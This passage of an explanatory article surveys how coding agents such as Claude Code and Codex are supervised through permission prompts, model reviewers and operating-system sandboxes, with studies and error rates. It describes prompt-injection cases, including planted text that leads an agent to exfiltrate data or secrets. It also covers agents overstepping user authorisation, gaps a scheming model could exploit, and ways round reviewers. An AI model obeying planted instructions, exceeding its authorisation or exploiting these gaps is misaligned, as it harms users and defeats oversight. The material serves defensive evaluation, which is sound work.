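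A more charitable explanation is that experienced users watch the agent instead of approving each step. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an Anthropic study, the use of automatic approval in Claude Code rises from about 20 percent among new users to over 40 percent among those with 750 or more sessions, but the rate of user interruptions also rises, from 5 to about 9 percent. Watching works well when an agent is editing the wrong module, but it helps little when a command can delete a database before the user has read it.

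### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how well people catch a bad request. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

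The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

With more than a thousand testers, chance explains little of the overall result, but the setting may explain a good deal. The testers had no projects or data of their own to lose, and people are less careful when they think the environment is safe. In a survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 82.2 percent of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. The figure of 13.6 percent is therefore probably too low for developers working on a company's production code. On the other hand, a command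 that clearly didn't belong should have stood out, and people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder.

The decline over a session is harder to interpret. In its article, Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the late figure comes from different people than the early one, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic also had a reason to show human review at its weakest, because it published the study while announcing that a model would replace these prompts by default.

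People were much more alert in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The 34 who were asked to approve each action refused 59.6 percent of those that went beyond the assigned task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 20 volunteers who were shown a conventional prompt refused 45 percent of unsafe requests.

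In both of these studies, however, participants only had to judge requests, and bad ones were common, making up 7 of 18 actions in Yan's study and 6 of 12 in Hossain and colleagues' study. A programmer has other work to do and may click through hundreds of safe commands before a dangerous one appears. In that respect, Anthropic's experiment is the most realistic of the three, despite its artificial setting.

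### What developers report about themselves

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from a survey of 203 coding-agent users in August and September 2026. The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of 583 submissions as incomplete, careless or otherwise unusable. They had recruited 124 of the remaining respondents mainly through LinkedIn and the other 79 through Prolific, a paid survey platform. Half of the 203 respondents used agents every day, and 79 percent listed Claude Code among the agents they used most.

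The survey asked respondents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. But 64 percent gave one of those answers for at least one type.

Of respondents who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none). Only 46 respondents knew of no such problem, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often respondents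 had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes to files, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without reviewing them properly. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

These answers describe habits, not missed dangers, so they don't confirm the 13.6 percent figure. Approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable, and respondents weren't asked which commands they had already allowed by rule. People may also overestimate how careful they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default; some chose more than one answer. A third said they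 had become less careful over time, which fits the decline Anthropic measured. Still, the surveys weaken the objection to the experiment that real developers working on real projects would reliably pay attention.

### Asking fewer and better questions

Researchers have worked on both the content of prompts and their number. Hossain and colleagues worked on the content. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

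They compared four prompts, each with 20 volunteers who made 12 decisions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

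Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, which only reorganised it, may have made no difference, since the uncertainty range for its effect includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long to answer as with the plainest one. A hundred prompts would take about 55 minutes instead of 27, so prompts this detailed are practical only if the harness shows them rarely.

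In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compare 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. Twelve of the proposals try to spare users the work of specifying permissions, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the task. The commercial agents mostly either prompt users often or use an automatic reviewer that users have little control over. Michael and Roesner argue for asking users less, making rules precise, and enforcing them with ordinary code, but they found no proposal that fully combines the three. They also found that only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

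Rules could also come from users' past answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues built an assistant that uses machine learning to predict a user's future decisions (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 2025). Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. Anthropic's testers approved nearly everything, so a system trained on their answers would learn to do the same.

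Yan's experiment suggests that asking people fewer questions doesn't necessarily lead to better answers. A second group of 35 people first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group stopped only 97 of 245 overreaching actions, about 40 percent. When a prompt for such an action did appear, they approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the group that had to approve everything. These results come from people who weren't developers, deciding on everyday actions like buying a lounge pass.

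### Whether plans are the better thing to approve

Asking the user to approve a plan covers many actions with one question. The plan is also in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what they asked for. Wu, Wermke and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, and the 39 percent rejection rate suggests that users take such questions seriously.

But the rate mixes two things. Let b be the share of requests that a user would reject after understanding them fully, and d the share of those that the user actually rejects. If nobody rejects a request they would really have wanted, the rejection rate is

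R = b × d.

Users reject 3 percent of commands. They could be catching every unwanted command if only 3 percent are unwanted, or just 15 percent of them if 20 percent are unwanted. Users reject 39 percent of plans, so at least 39 percent of plans must be unwanted. Users therefore reject plans more often at least partly because they find more to object to in them. They must also catch at least 39 percent of the plans they don't want, since that would be the rate even if every plan were unwanted. This means users do read plans and catch a fair share of the ones they dislike.

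Users probably reject plans mostly to correct the agent, rather than because they have spotted a danger. In the survey of 203 users, 65 percent said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34 percent because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) supports early checks on similar grounds. In that study, 39 of 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming only at the end, and the largest time savings came when the agent had made a mistake early. Testing whether plan approval also makes agents safer would require hiding a harmful step in a plan and counting how many people notice, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands. Anthropic's comparison of rejection rates doesn't show whether people would notice such a step.

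Even an attentive user can't catch every risk by reviewing a plan, because some risks appear only after approval. A plan to fix the date test might be "install the missing package, correct the parser, run the tests", which the user can see is the right job. But the user approves it before the package's install script runs and before the agent reads any instructions planted in the test output. Approval offers no protection from either unless the harness also holds the agent to the plan. CapScope's frozen ceiling on permissions is one way to do that, and users could review such a ceiling as a plan in plain words.

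## A second model that reviews actions in place of the user

Since users approve almost every permission prompt, some harnesses now send these requests to a model reviewer instead. Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Unlike a permission rule, a model reviewer can take the task into account, so it can allow a force-push that the user asked for and block one that they didn't. The biggest difference between the two products is that auto mode checks most shell commands, while Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox.

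### How auto mode decides

Suppose Claude Code is fixing the failing date test and tries to read some files, edit the parser, install a package, run the tests and push the result. Each action goes through checks in a fixed order. Anthropic's documentation describes this order, and its March article describes the two stages of the review itself.

1. **Rules.** The user's deny rules block an action and "ask" rules still bring up a prompt. A narrow "allow" rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets the command run without review. Rules that allow a whole interpreter have no effect in auto mode.
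2. **Safe actions.** Claude Code allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder. Edits to a few protected paths are an exception, and the first read outside the folder brings up a prompt.
3. **Fast filter.** Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and the start of a sub-agent. The reviewer first answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
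4. **Reasoned check.** If the filter flags the action, the same model gets the same input again, but with an instruction to reason before it answers. This second answer decides.

Most actions pass the filter, so Claude Code uses reasoning only on the few that don't. The second check gets the same input as the first, so the server can reuse most of its work, which reduces the compute needed.

The reviewer's instructions list actions to block, exceptions, and ways to tell whether the user has authorised an action. The blocked actions include merging a pull request that no human has approved and disabling a test that guards a security feature. The exceptions include pushes to the project's own repository and packages that the project already declares. The user can lift most of the blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, Anthropic says that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a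 force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. No request in the conversation can lift the block on sending private data outside.

The user can also add restrictions in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer looks for them in the transcript at every check, so a restriction can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

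By default, the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the repository's existing remotes. A company can list other trusted services in ordinary language. Claude Code ignores such lists in a repository's settings files, because otherwise a stranger could publish a repository that lists their own server as trusted.

### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's `CLAUDE.md`, an instruction file similar to `AGENTS.md`. Claude Code removes everything the agent wrote in its own words and all tool results.

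Anthropic withholds the agent's words from the reviewer because an agent can produce convincing reasons for a bad action, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved it earlier. It withholds tool results because planted instructions arrive through them. If test output contains an instruction to send the `.env` file to some address and the agent obeys, the reviewer receives only a command that sends secrets to a stranger, which it can judge without the agent's reason for proposing it.

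Anthropic tested other combinations of input for the reviewer. When the input included the agent's words and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps by having the harness collect facts itself. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and passes the result to the reviewer. According to Anthropic's August article, Claude Code also checks whether a push would go to a public repository.

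Including `CLAUDE.md` in the reviewer's input conflicts with the principle of keeping untrusted text out, because the file can come from the repository. It lets a team write "never force push" once for both the agent and the reviewer, but all three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through a file of this kind.

### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of trying to get around the block, and then continues. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one more attempt instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and returns to auto mode once the user approves the action.

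Claude Code at first ended unattended runs that reached this limit, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, they now continue without the blocked action. This is more convenient, but it removes the limit on how often an unattended agent can try. If the reviewer doesn't answer, the action doesn't run.

Sub-agents need extra checks because their instructions come from the main agent. Those instructions would look like a user's request to a reviewer that saw only the sub-agent's conversation, so everything in them would seem authorised. Claude Code therefore reviews the assignment before the sub-agent starts. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions as it works and its whole record at the end. If that final review finds a problem, Claude Code only warns the main agent.

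Users at first had to turn on auto mode themselves. Since 14 August 2026, it has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, and recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex's reviewer has much less to do because the sandbox already limits routine work. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer checked only 720 and denied 7. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

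In the date-test example, the agent can edit the parser and run the tests without review, but installing the package needs the network, which is off by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe what happens next:

1. The agent asks to run the install outside the sandbox's limits.
2. Codex sends the request and a shortened transcript to a second Codex agent, called Guardian in the source code, whose only job is to decide on it.
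3. The reviewer assesses the risk and how clearly the user authorised the action. It can approve low and medium risks if the policy permits them. A high risk also needs enough authorisation from the user, and a critical one is always refused.
4. If the reviewer approves, the install runs. If not, the agent gets the reason and has to choose a materially safer path or ask the user.

Like Claude Code, Codex doesn't run an action when the review fails or times out. It ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

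OpenAI does nearly the opposite and gives its reviewer the whole transcript except the agent's hidden reasoning, so the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the output of tools. The reviewer can also look things up, although it rarely does. It could therefore find out where "job abc123" came from, but it can also read text planted in a tool result. The shorter transcript worked better in Anthropic's test, at least for overeager actions and with Anthropic's models. OpenAI's article reports no such comparison.

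Codex sends its requests to the user unless auto-review is turned on. OpenAI turns it on for its own staff but also requires the sandbox, so that they can't use the reviewer as a substitute for the sandbox. OpenAI advises against broad rules, such as one that allows every `python` command, but Codex leaves them in force, whereas Claude Code suspends them in auto mode. The reviewer's policy is public in the Codex repository, and a company can replace parts of it.

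Cursor, a proprietary code editor with its own agent, has a reviewer that is also called Auto-review. It can open files in the project before deciding, because the effect of a command like `python script.py` depends on what is in the file. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of chats lead to an interruption. They built its tests from 6,122 labelled actions by Cursor's own developers, plus synthetic dangerous cases, but don't publish how many dangerous actions it misses.

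Two other open-source tools use models more sparingly. In Hermes, an optional second model reviews commands that match the list of dangerous patterns, and can approve them, refuse them or leave them to the user. This reduces the number of prompts, but the model never reviews dangerous commands that the patterns miss. OpenHands can combine the agent's rating of its own action with ratings from other analysers. The agent's rating takes almost no extra computation because it comes with the tool call. However, Anthropic withholds this kind of evidence from its reviewer, because an agent that mistakes an unsafe action for a safe one will rate it as safe.

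### Error rates that the makers report

A reviewer can block a harmless action or miss a dangerous one. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rates for both kinds of mistake.

| Reviewer and date | Test set | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% | |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | | 17% |
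| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | | 11% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Requests that OpenAI staff had approved | 0.9% | |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | | 0.7% |

By OpenAI's definitions, Auto-review caught 90.3 percent of the overeager actions and 99.3 percent of the injections that run external code, steal secrets or upload data. It caught 90.2 percent of injections across all categories, including deletions and tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

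The table doesn't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic's 17 percent is based on real agent actions, whereas OpenAI tested on synthetic cases. Auto-review's 0.9 percent also comes from a harder set of actions, because the sandbox had already removed the routine ones. Staff may also have approved some requests that they should have refused.

The 17 percent miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is a rough estimate because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 percent. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they include no overeager actions that everyone overlooked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

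An example shows what these rates mean in practice. Suppose auto mode reviews N = 10,000 actions, of which D = 20 are dangerous. The figure of 20 is invented, since nobody knows the real one. With a false-block rate f = 0.004 and a miss rate m = 0.17:

- false blocks: f × (N − D) = 0.004 × 9,980 ≈ 40
- correct blocks: (1 − m) × D = 0.83 × 20 ≈ 17
- misses: m × D = 0.17 × 20 ≈ 3

So only 17 of 57 blocks are correct, even though the reviewer blocks only one in 250 harmless actions. If 2 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous instead of 20, about 24 of every 25 blocks would be mistakes. A user who checks the blocked actions will therefore find that most are harmless, and may start to dismiss blocks as readily as the prompts that the reviewer replaced.

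The same numbers show why Anthropic uses two stages. The fast filter alone blocks 8.5 percent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 percent of overeager ones. In the example, that comes to about 850 false blocks and one missed dangerous action. The reasoned check removes about 800 of the false blocks but lets through two additional dangerous actions.

In the tester study that Anthropic published in August, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so also having them approve each command would have added very little. The test used clearly dangerous commands, but whether an overeager action is acceptable often depends on what the user meant.

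Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, and developers with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

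### The Trajectory Labs comparison

Only one published test compares auto mode with Codex's Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, and reported it in the August article that announced the new default. The testers ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data or a fraudulent payment.

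| | With the model reviewer | With approvals bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Those models resisted nearly all the attacks without the reviewer too, so the test provides little evidence about what auto mode adds. It provides more evidence about Auto-review, because attacks on Codex succeeded less than a third as often with Auto-review as in Full Access mode. Some of that difference may come from the sandbox, which Full Access mode also turns off.

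None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be a few percent, because the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent tests. On the other hand, the attackers had tuned their scenarios against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, which if anything should have made the test harder for Claude than for GPT.

The result for Codex is also out of date. The test used version 0.144.5, from July, and Anthropic notes in its article that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.169.0 on 13 November. The testers also connected both agents to a browser through their own software, so the results don't cover any protection in the companies' own browser extensions.

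Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a repository was public, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, accepted in August that auto mode was better than constant prompts. But he pointed to the 11 percent of dangerous commands it missed and asked for more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package whose code runs during what looks like an ordinary setup step.

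### Independent tests

An early independent test of auto mode gave much worse results than Anthropic's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests for server and deployment work in which the goal was clear but the exact target or acceptable risk was not. The agent carried out 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

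Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. When a command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file. Anthropic's reason for not reviewing these edits is that version control makes them easy to inspect, which holds for source code but less well for a file that controls a running service. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did check, it still missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones.

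Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and say that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's. They chose requests that don't make clear what the user permitted, which is what Anthropic found its reviewer misjudged most often. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has since changed the rules and the model, so error rates on such requests may now be lower.

A newer test, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), uses two benchmarks. SABER consists of 682 programming requests that can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data, if the agent carries them out naively. In YoloFS-Ext, which the researchers built themselves, the user asks the agent to run a tool in the project, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks is paired with a safe one that has the same request and command but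 a harmless tool.

| | SABER tasks that ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, the researchers' design, in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode prevented little of the harm hidden in tools, as Willison had expected. The researchers ran the real Claude Code program, but with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and gpt-5.6-luna as the reviewer, so the test doesn't measure the product as Anthropic sells it. Anthropic's models might do better at both jobs. But a stronger reviewer that receives only the command would still have the same trouble with the twins, because its input is identical for the dangerous tool and the harmless one.

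The experiment didn't include Codex. According to the paper, most of the harm in its benchmarks happens inside the workspace, where Codex's default sandbox allows changes, so it would never reach the reviewer.

### Running the command before judging it

Caper deals with this problem by running a command first and asking the reviewer afterwards. Suppose an agent proposes `make clean && make` to rebuild a user's project. This normally deletes the old build files and recompiles the project. But the Makefile determines what "clean" deletes, and in one of the paper's examples it deletes the source code and Git history.

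1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, records what the command does to files and connections, and holds back the output.
3. Ordinary code condenses the recording into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any secrets the command read. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes long, compared with 62.5 for the raw recording.
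4. A model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Observed effects mainly help the reviewer recognise harmless commands. Without the report, the same reviewer let 17.6 percent of the YoloFS-Ext tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects by reading the files involved, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. With the observed effects, it blocked 1 percent of the twins, and 7.8 percent of the tasks ended in harm. This matters for reviewers such as Cursor's, which read project files before deciding, because reading a script can reveal a danger without showing whether the script is safe.

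Once the reviewer had the report of a command's effects, adding the whole conversation didn't help. The reviewer let 1 percent of the tasks (one task) end in harm when it saw only the command and its effects, compared with 7.8 percent (eight tasks) when it also saw the conversation. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the result agrees with Anthropic's finding that a shorter transcript can be better. The result probably wouldn't hold for a request like "clean up old branches", where the reviewer has to know what the user asked for.

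Caper added only about half a second to each allowed command, and model calls cost 1.9 US cents per task, compared with 1.7 for the same reviewer without the report. The bigger limitation is that Caper can undo only what happens inside its container. It can't take back a message or a change to a remote database, so it keeps the network off during the trial run. Wu and colleagues say it could allow access to package registries, since any changes a package makes in the container can still be rolled back. Deployments and other work on live systems would need some other check.

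The comparison also favours Caper because the researchers designed YoloFS-Ext around harm that the text of a command doesn't show. Replacing auto mode's reviewer with Caper inside Claude Code reduced harm by almost nine-tenths on YoloFS-Ext, but by about a third on SABER, a benchmark that others created. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about Caper and writes code that does no harm during the trial run.

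### Models that hide what they intend

Both companies warn against relying on a reviewer alone. Anthropic states in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises people to keep reviewing sensitive operations themselves. OpenAI's testers found cases in which Auto-review approved commands it should have refused, and OpenAI doesn't expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees.

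Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also write that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", meaning a model that strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. Auto mode's reviewer similarly doesn't check edits in the project folder. Anthropic argues that its reviewer can still catch a model that conceals its reasoning if the action itself breaks a rule, and that monitoring the model's reasoning could catch some cases where the action looks harmless. AI control research assumes that a model may be working against its overseers, and studies how people could still use it safely.

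## Sandboxes that limit files, network and credentials

In a sandbox, the operating system runs each command with fewer rights than the user has and applies the same limits to every program the command starts. If a package's install script tries to overwrite a file outside the project, the attempt fails.

### How an operating system confines a process

A running program, or process, has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to use the disk or the network. It does this by making a system call, such as "open this file" or "connect to this address". The kernel checks the call against the rights of the account that started the process. For an agent's commands, that account is normally the developer's.

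Harnesses use three features of Linux to make this check stricter:

- Namespaces give a process its own version of part of the system. In its own mount namespace, some folders can be read-only or missing. In a network namespace with no connections, it has no route to the internet.
- Landlock lets a process give up access to files. The process lists the folders it still needs, and from then on the kernel refuses the rest.
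- Seccomp filters system calls, for example by refusing those that open network connections.

A process can't lift these limits once they apply, and every process it starts inherits them. The kernel blocks a forbidden deletion whether it comes from `rm -rf` or from a Python script, because both need a system call to remove a file.

### One test run through Codex on Linux

*Inside the Codex Sandbox* (2026), a third-party guide, lists four sandbox modes for Codex CLI. `read-only` allows no writes, and `workspace-write` allows them in the project and any folders the user adds. `external-sandbox` applies no limits of its own because the agent already runs in a container, and `danger-full-access` removes all sandbox limits.

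Suppose the agent runs `npm run test -- dates` in `workspace-write` mode and no permission rule covers the command. (In Codex, an "allow" rule would also take the command out of the sandbox.) Codex passes the command to a helper program, which calls Bubblewrap, an open-source tool for setting up namespaces. In simplified form, the call looks like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --bind    ~/code/dates        ~/code/dates \
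      --ro-bind ~/code/dates/.git   ~/code/dates/.git \
      --ro-bind ~/code/dates/.codex ~/code/dates/.codex \
      --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      npm run test -- dates
```

1. The first line makes the whole disk visible to the command but read-only.
2. The second makes the project folder writable again.
3. The next two lines make `.git` and `.codex` inside the project read-only. If one of these folders doesn't exist yet, the helper blocks its place so that the command can't create it.
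4. The `--unshare` options create separate namespaces for user accounts, processes and the network. The new network namespace has no connection to the outside.
5. Before the command starts, the helper sets a flag that stops it from gaining extra privileges, for example through `sudo`, and adds a seccomp filter against network calls.
6. npm starts the test runner, and the test runner executes the tests, all under the same limits.

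The third step is necessary because some files in a project take effect later, outside the sandbox. Git can run scripts stored in `.git` during a commit, so any script the agent added there would run with full rights the next time the developer commits. The `.codex` folder holds project settings, including permission rules. The third step also prevents the agent from committing its fix from inside the sandbox, because a commit writes to `.git`.

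If a test tries to write a cache file in the home directory, the kernel returns an error. Codex checks the exit code and error output for signs that the sandbox caused the failure. The agent can then ask to run the command outside the sandbox. The request goes to the user, or to the model reviewer if Auto-review is on.

*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) reports that Codex still used Landlock and seccomp on Linux in November 2025. Version 0.115.0 made Bubblewrap the default. Landlock's rules only add permissions, so it has no simple way to allow writing to a project folder while blocking writes to `.git` inside it. Bubblewrap can do this because a later rule can override an earlier one. But Bubblewrap is a separate program, and OpenAI instructs Linux users to install it before they start.

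### Seatbelt and restricted tokens

On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system, so the user has nothing to install. Codex generates a profile of allowed and forbidden operations and starts the command under it.

Windows has no equivalent that suits a coding agent. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users at first had to either approve nearly every command, even reads, or give Codex full access. Wiesen's team considered and rejected three built-in Windows features. AppContainer is for apps whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's needs aren't. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, separate from the developer's files and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it. Integrity labels would have let every low-trust process on the computer write to the project.

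The team built its own sandbox around write-restricted tokens. A token is the record of a process's identity and rights. With a write-restricted one, Windows checks each write twice. Let U(f) mean that the user may write to file f, and let R be a list of extra identities attached to the token. Then a write succeeds only if

U(f) ∧ (∃ s ∈ R: s may write to f).

Codex creates an artificial identity, "sandbox-write", and puts it on the list. It gives that identity write access to the project folder but denies it access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.

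Restricting network access was harder. The first version set environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address. This stopped Git and most package managers, but a program could ignore the variables and connect directly. Wiesen considered this too weak even for well-meaning software, since some programs ignore such settings. Windows Firewall could block connections properly, but it couldn't single out the sandboxed commands while they ran under the developer's account. Codex now creates two Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. This requires an administrator's approval during setup. The new accounts also need permission to read the developer's files, and a separate program has to start each command under one of the new accounts.

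### Letting some traffic through

Cutting off the network breaks package installs and many other everyday jobs. Harnesses therefore offer a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list before making the connection for a command. On Linux, Codex keeps the network namespace closed except for a single bridge to its proxy, so even programs that ignore proxy settings can't connect any other way.

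In Codex, the proxy and network access are separate settings. According to OpenAI, turning on the proxy while the network is off does nothing, and turning on the network without the proxy gives commands unrestricted network access. Users who want to allow only a few hosts need both settings on. An entry for `example.com` matches only that host, while `*.example.com` matches its subdomains but not `example.com`. For its own staff, the company allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also limits the agent's web fetches to pages in OpenAI's cache.

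If the network is off in the date-test example, an approved install of the missing package runs outside the sandbox, so the package's install script gets the developer's full rights. If the proxy is on and allows only the package registry, the install can run inside the sandbox, provided the package manager's cache folder is writable. A malicious script could still read the developer's files, but it could connect only to the registry. For routine installs, allowing a short list of hosts is therefore safer than repeatedly exempting commands from the sandbox.

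Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Agenten-Sandbox* that a list of allowed hosts doesn't check what a command sends to them. A company's own package mirror is safer to list than a public site where anybody can open an account and receive uploads.

### What each tool ships

Cornelißen noted in October 2026 that Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had built-in sandboxes. The open-source tools compared here vary more.

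| Tool | Sandbox | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Built in and on by default | Nothing on macOS; install Bubblewrap on Linux; approve the setup on Windows |
| Gemini CLI | Built in, with several backends, including Seatbelt and containers | Choose a backend |
| Claude Code | Built in for shell commands on macOS, Linux and WSL2, but off by default | Run `/sandbox` or change a setting |
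| OpenHands | Container workspaces | Have Docker running |
| Hermes | Several backends for running commands | Choose one that isolates them |
| OpenCode, Aider, Pi, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw | None by default | Add one from outside |

Barbaste and colleagues use Codex as their example of the most extensive safety system in a harness, because it combines rules, a model reviewer and a sandbox on three operating systems. At the other extreme, Mini-SWE-Agent limits only cost and the number of steps.

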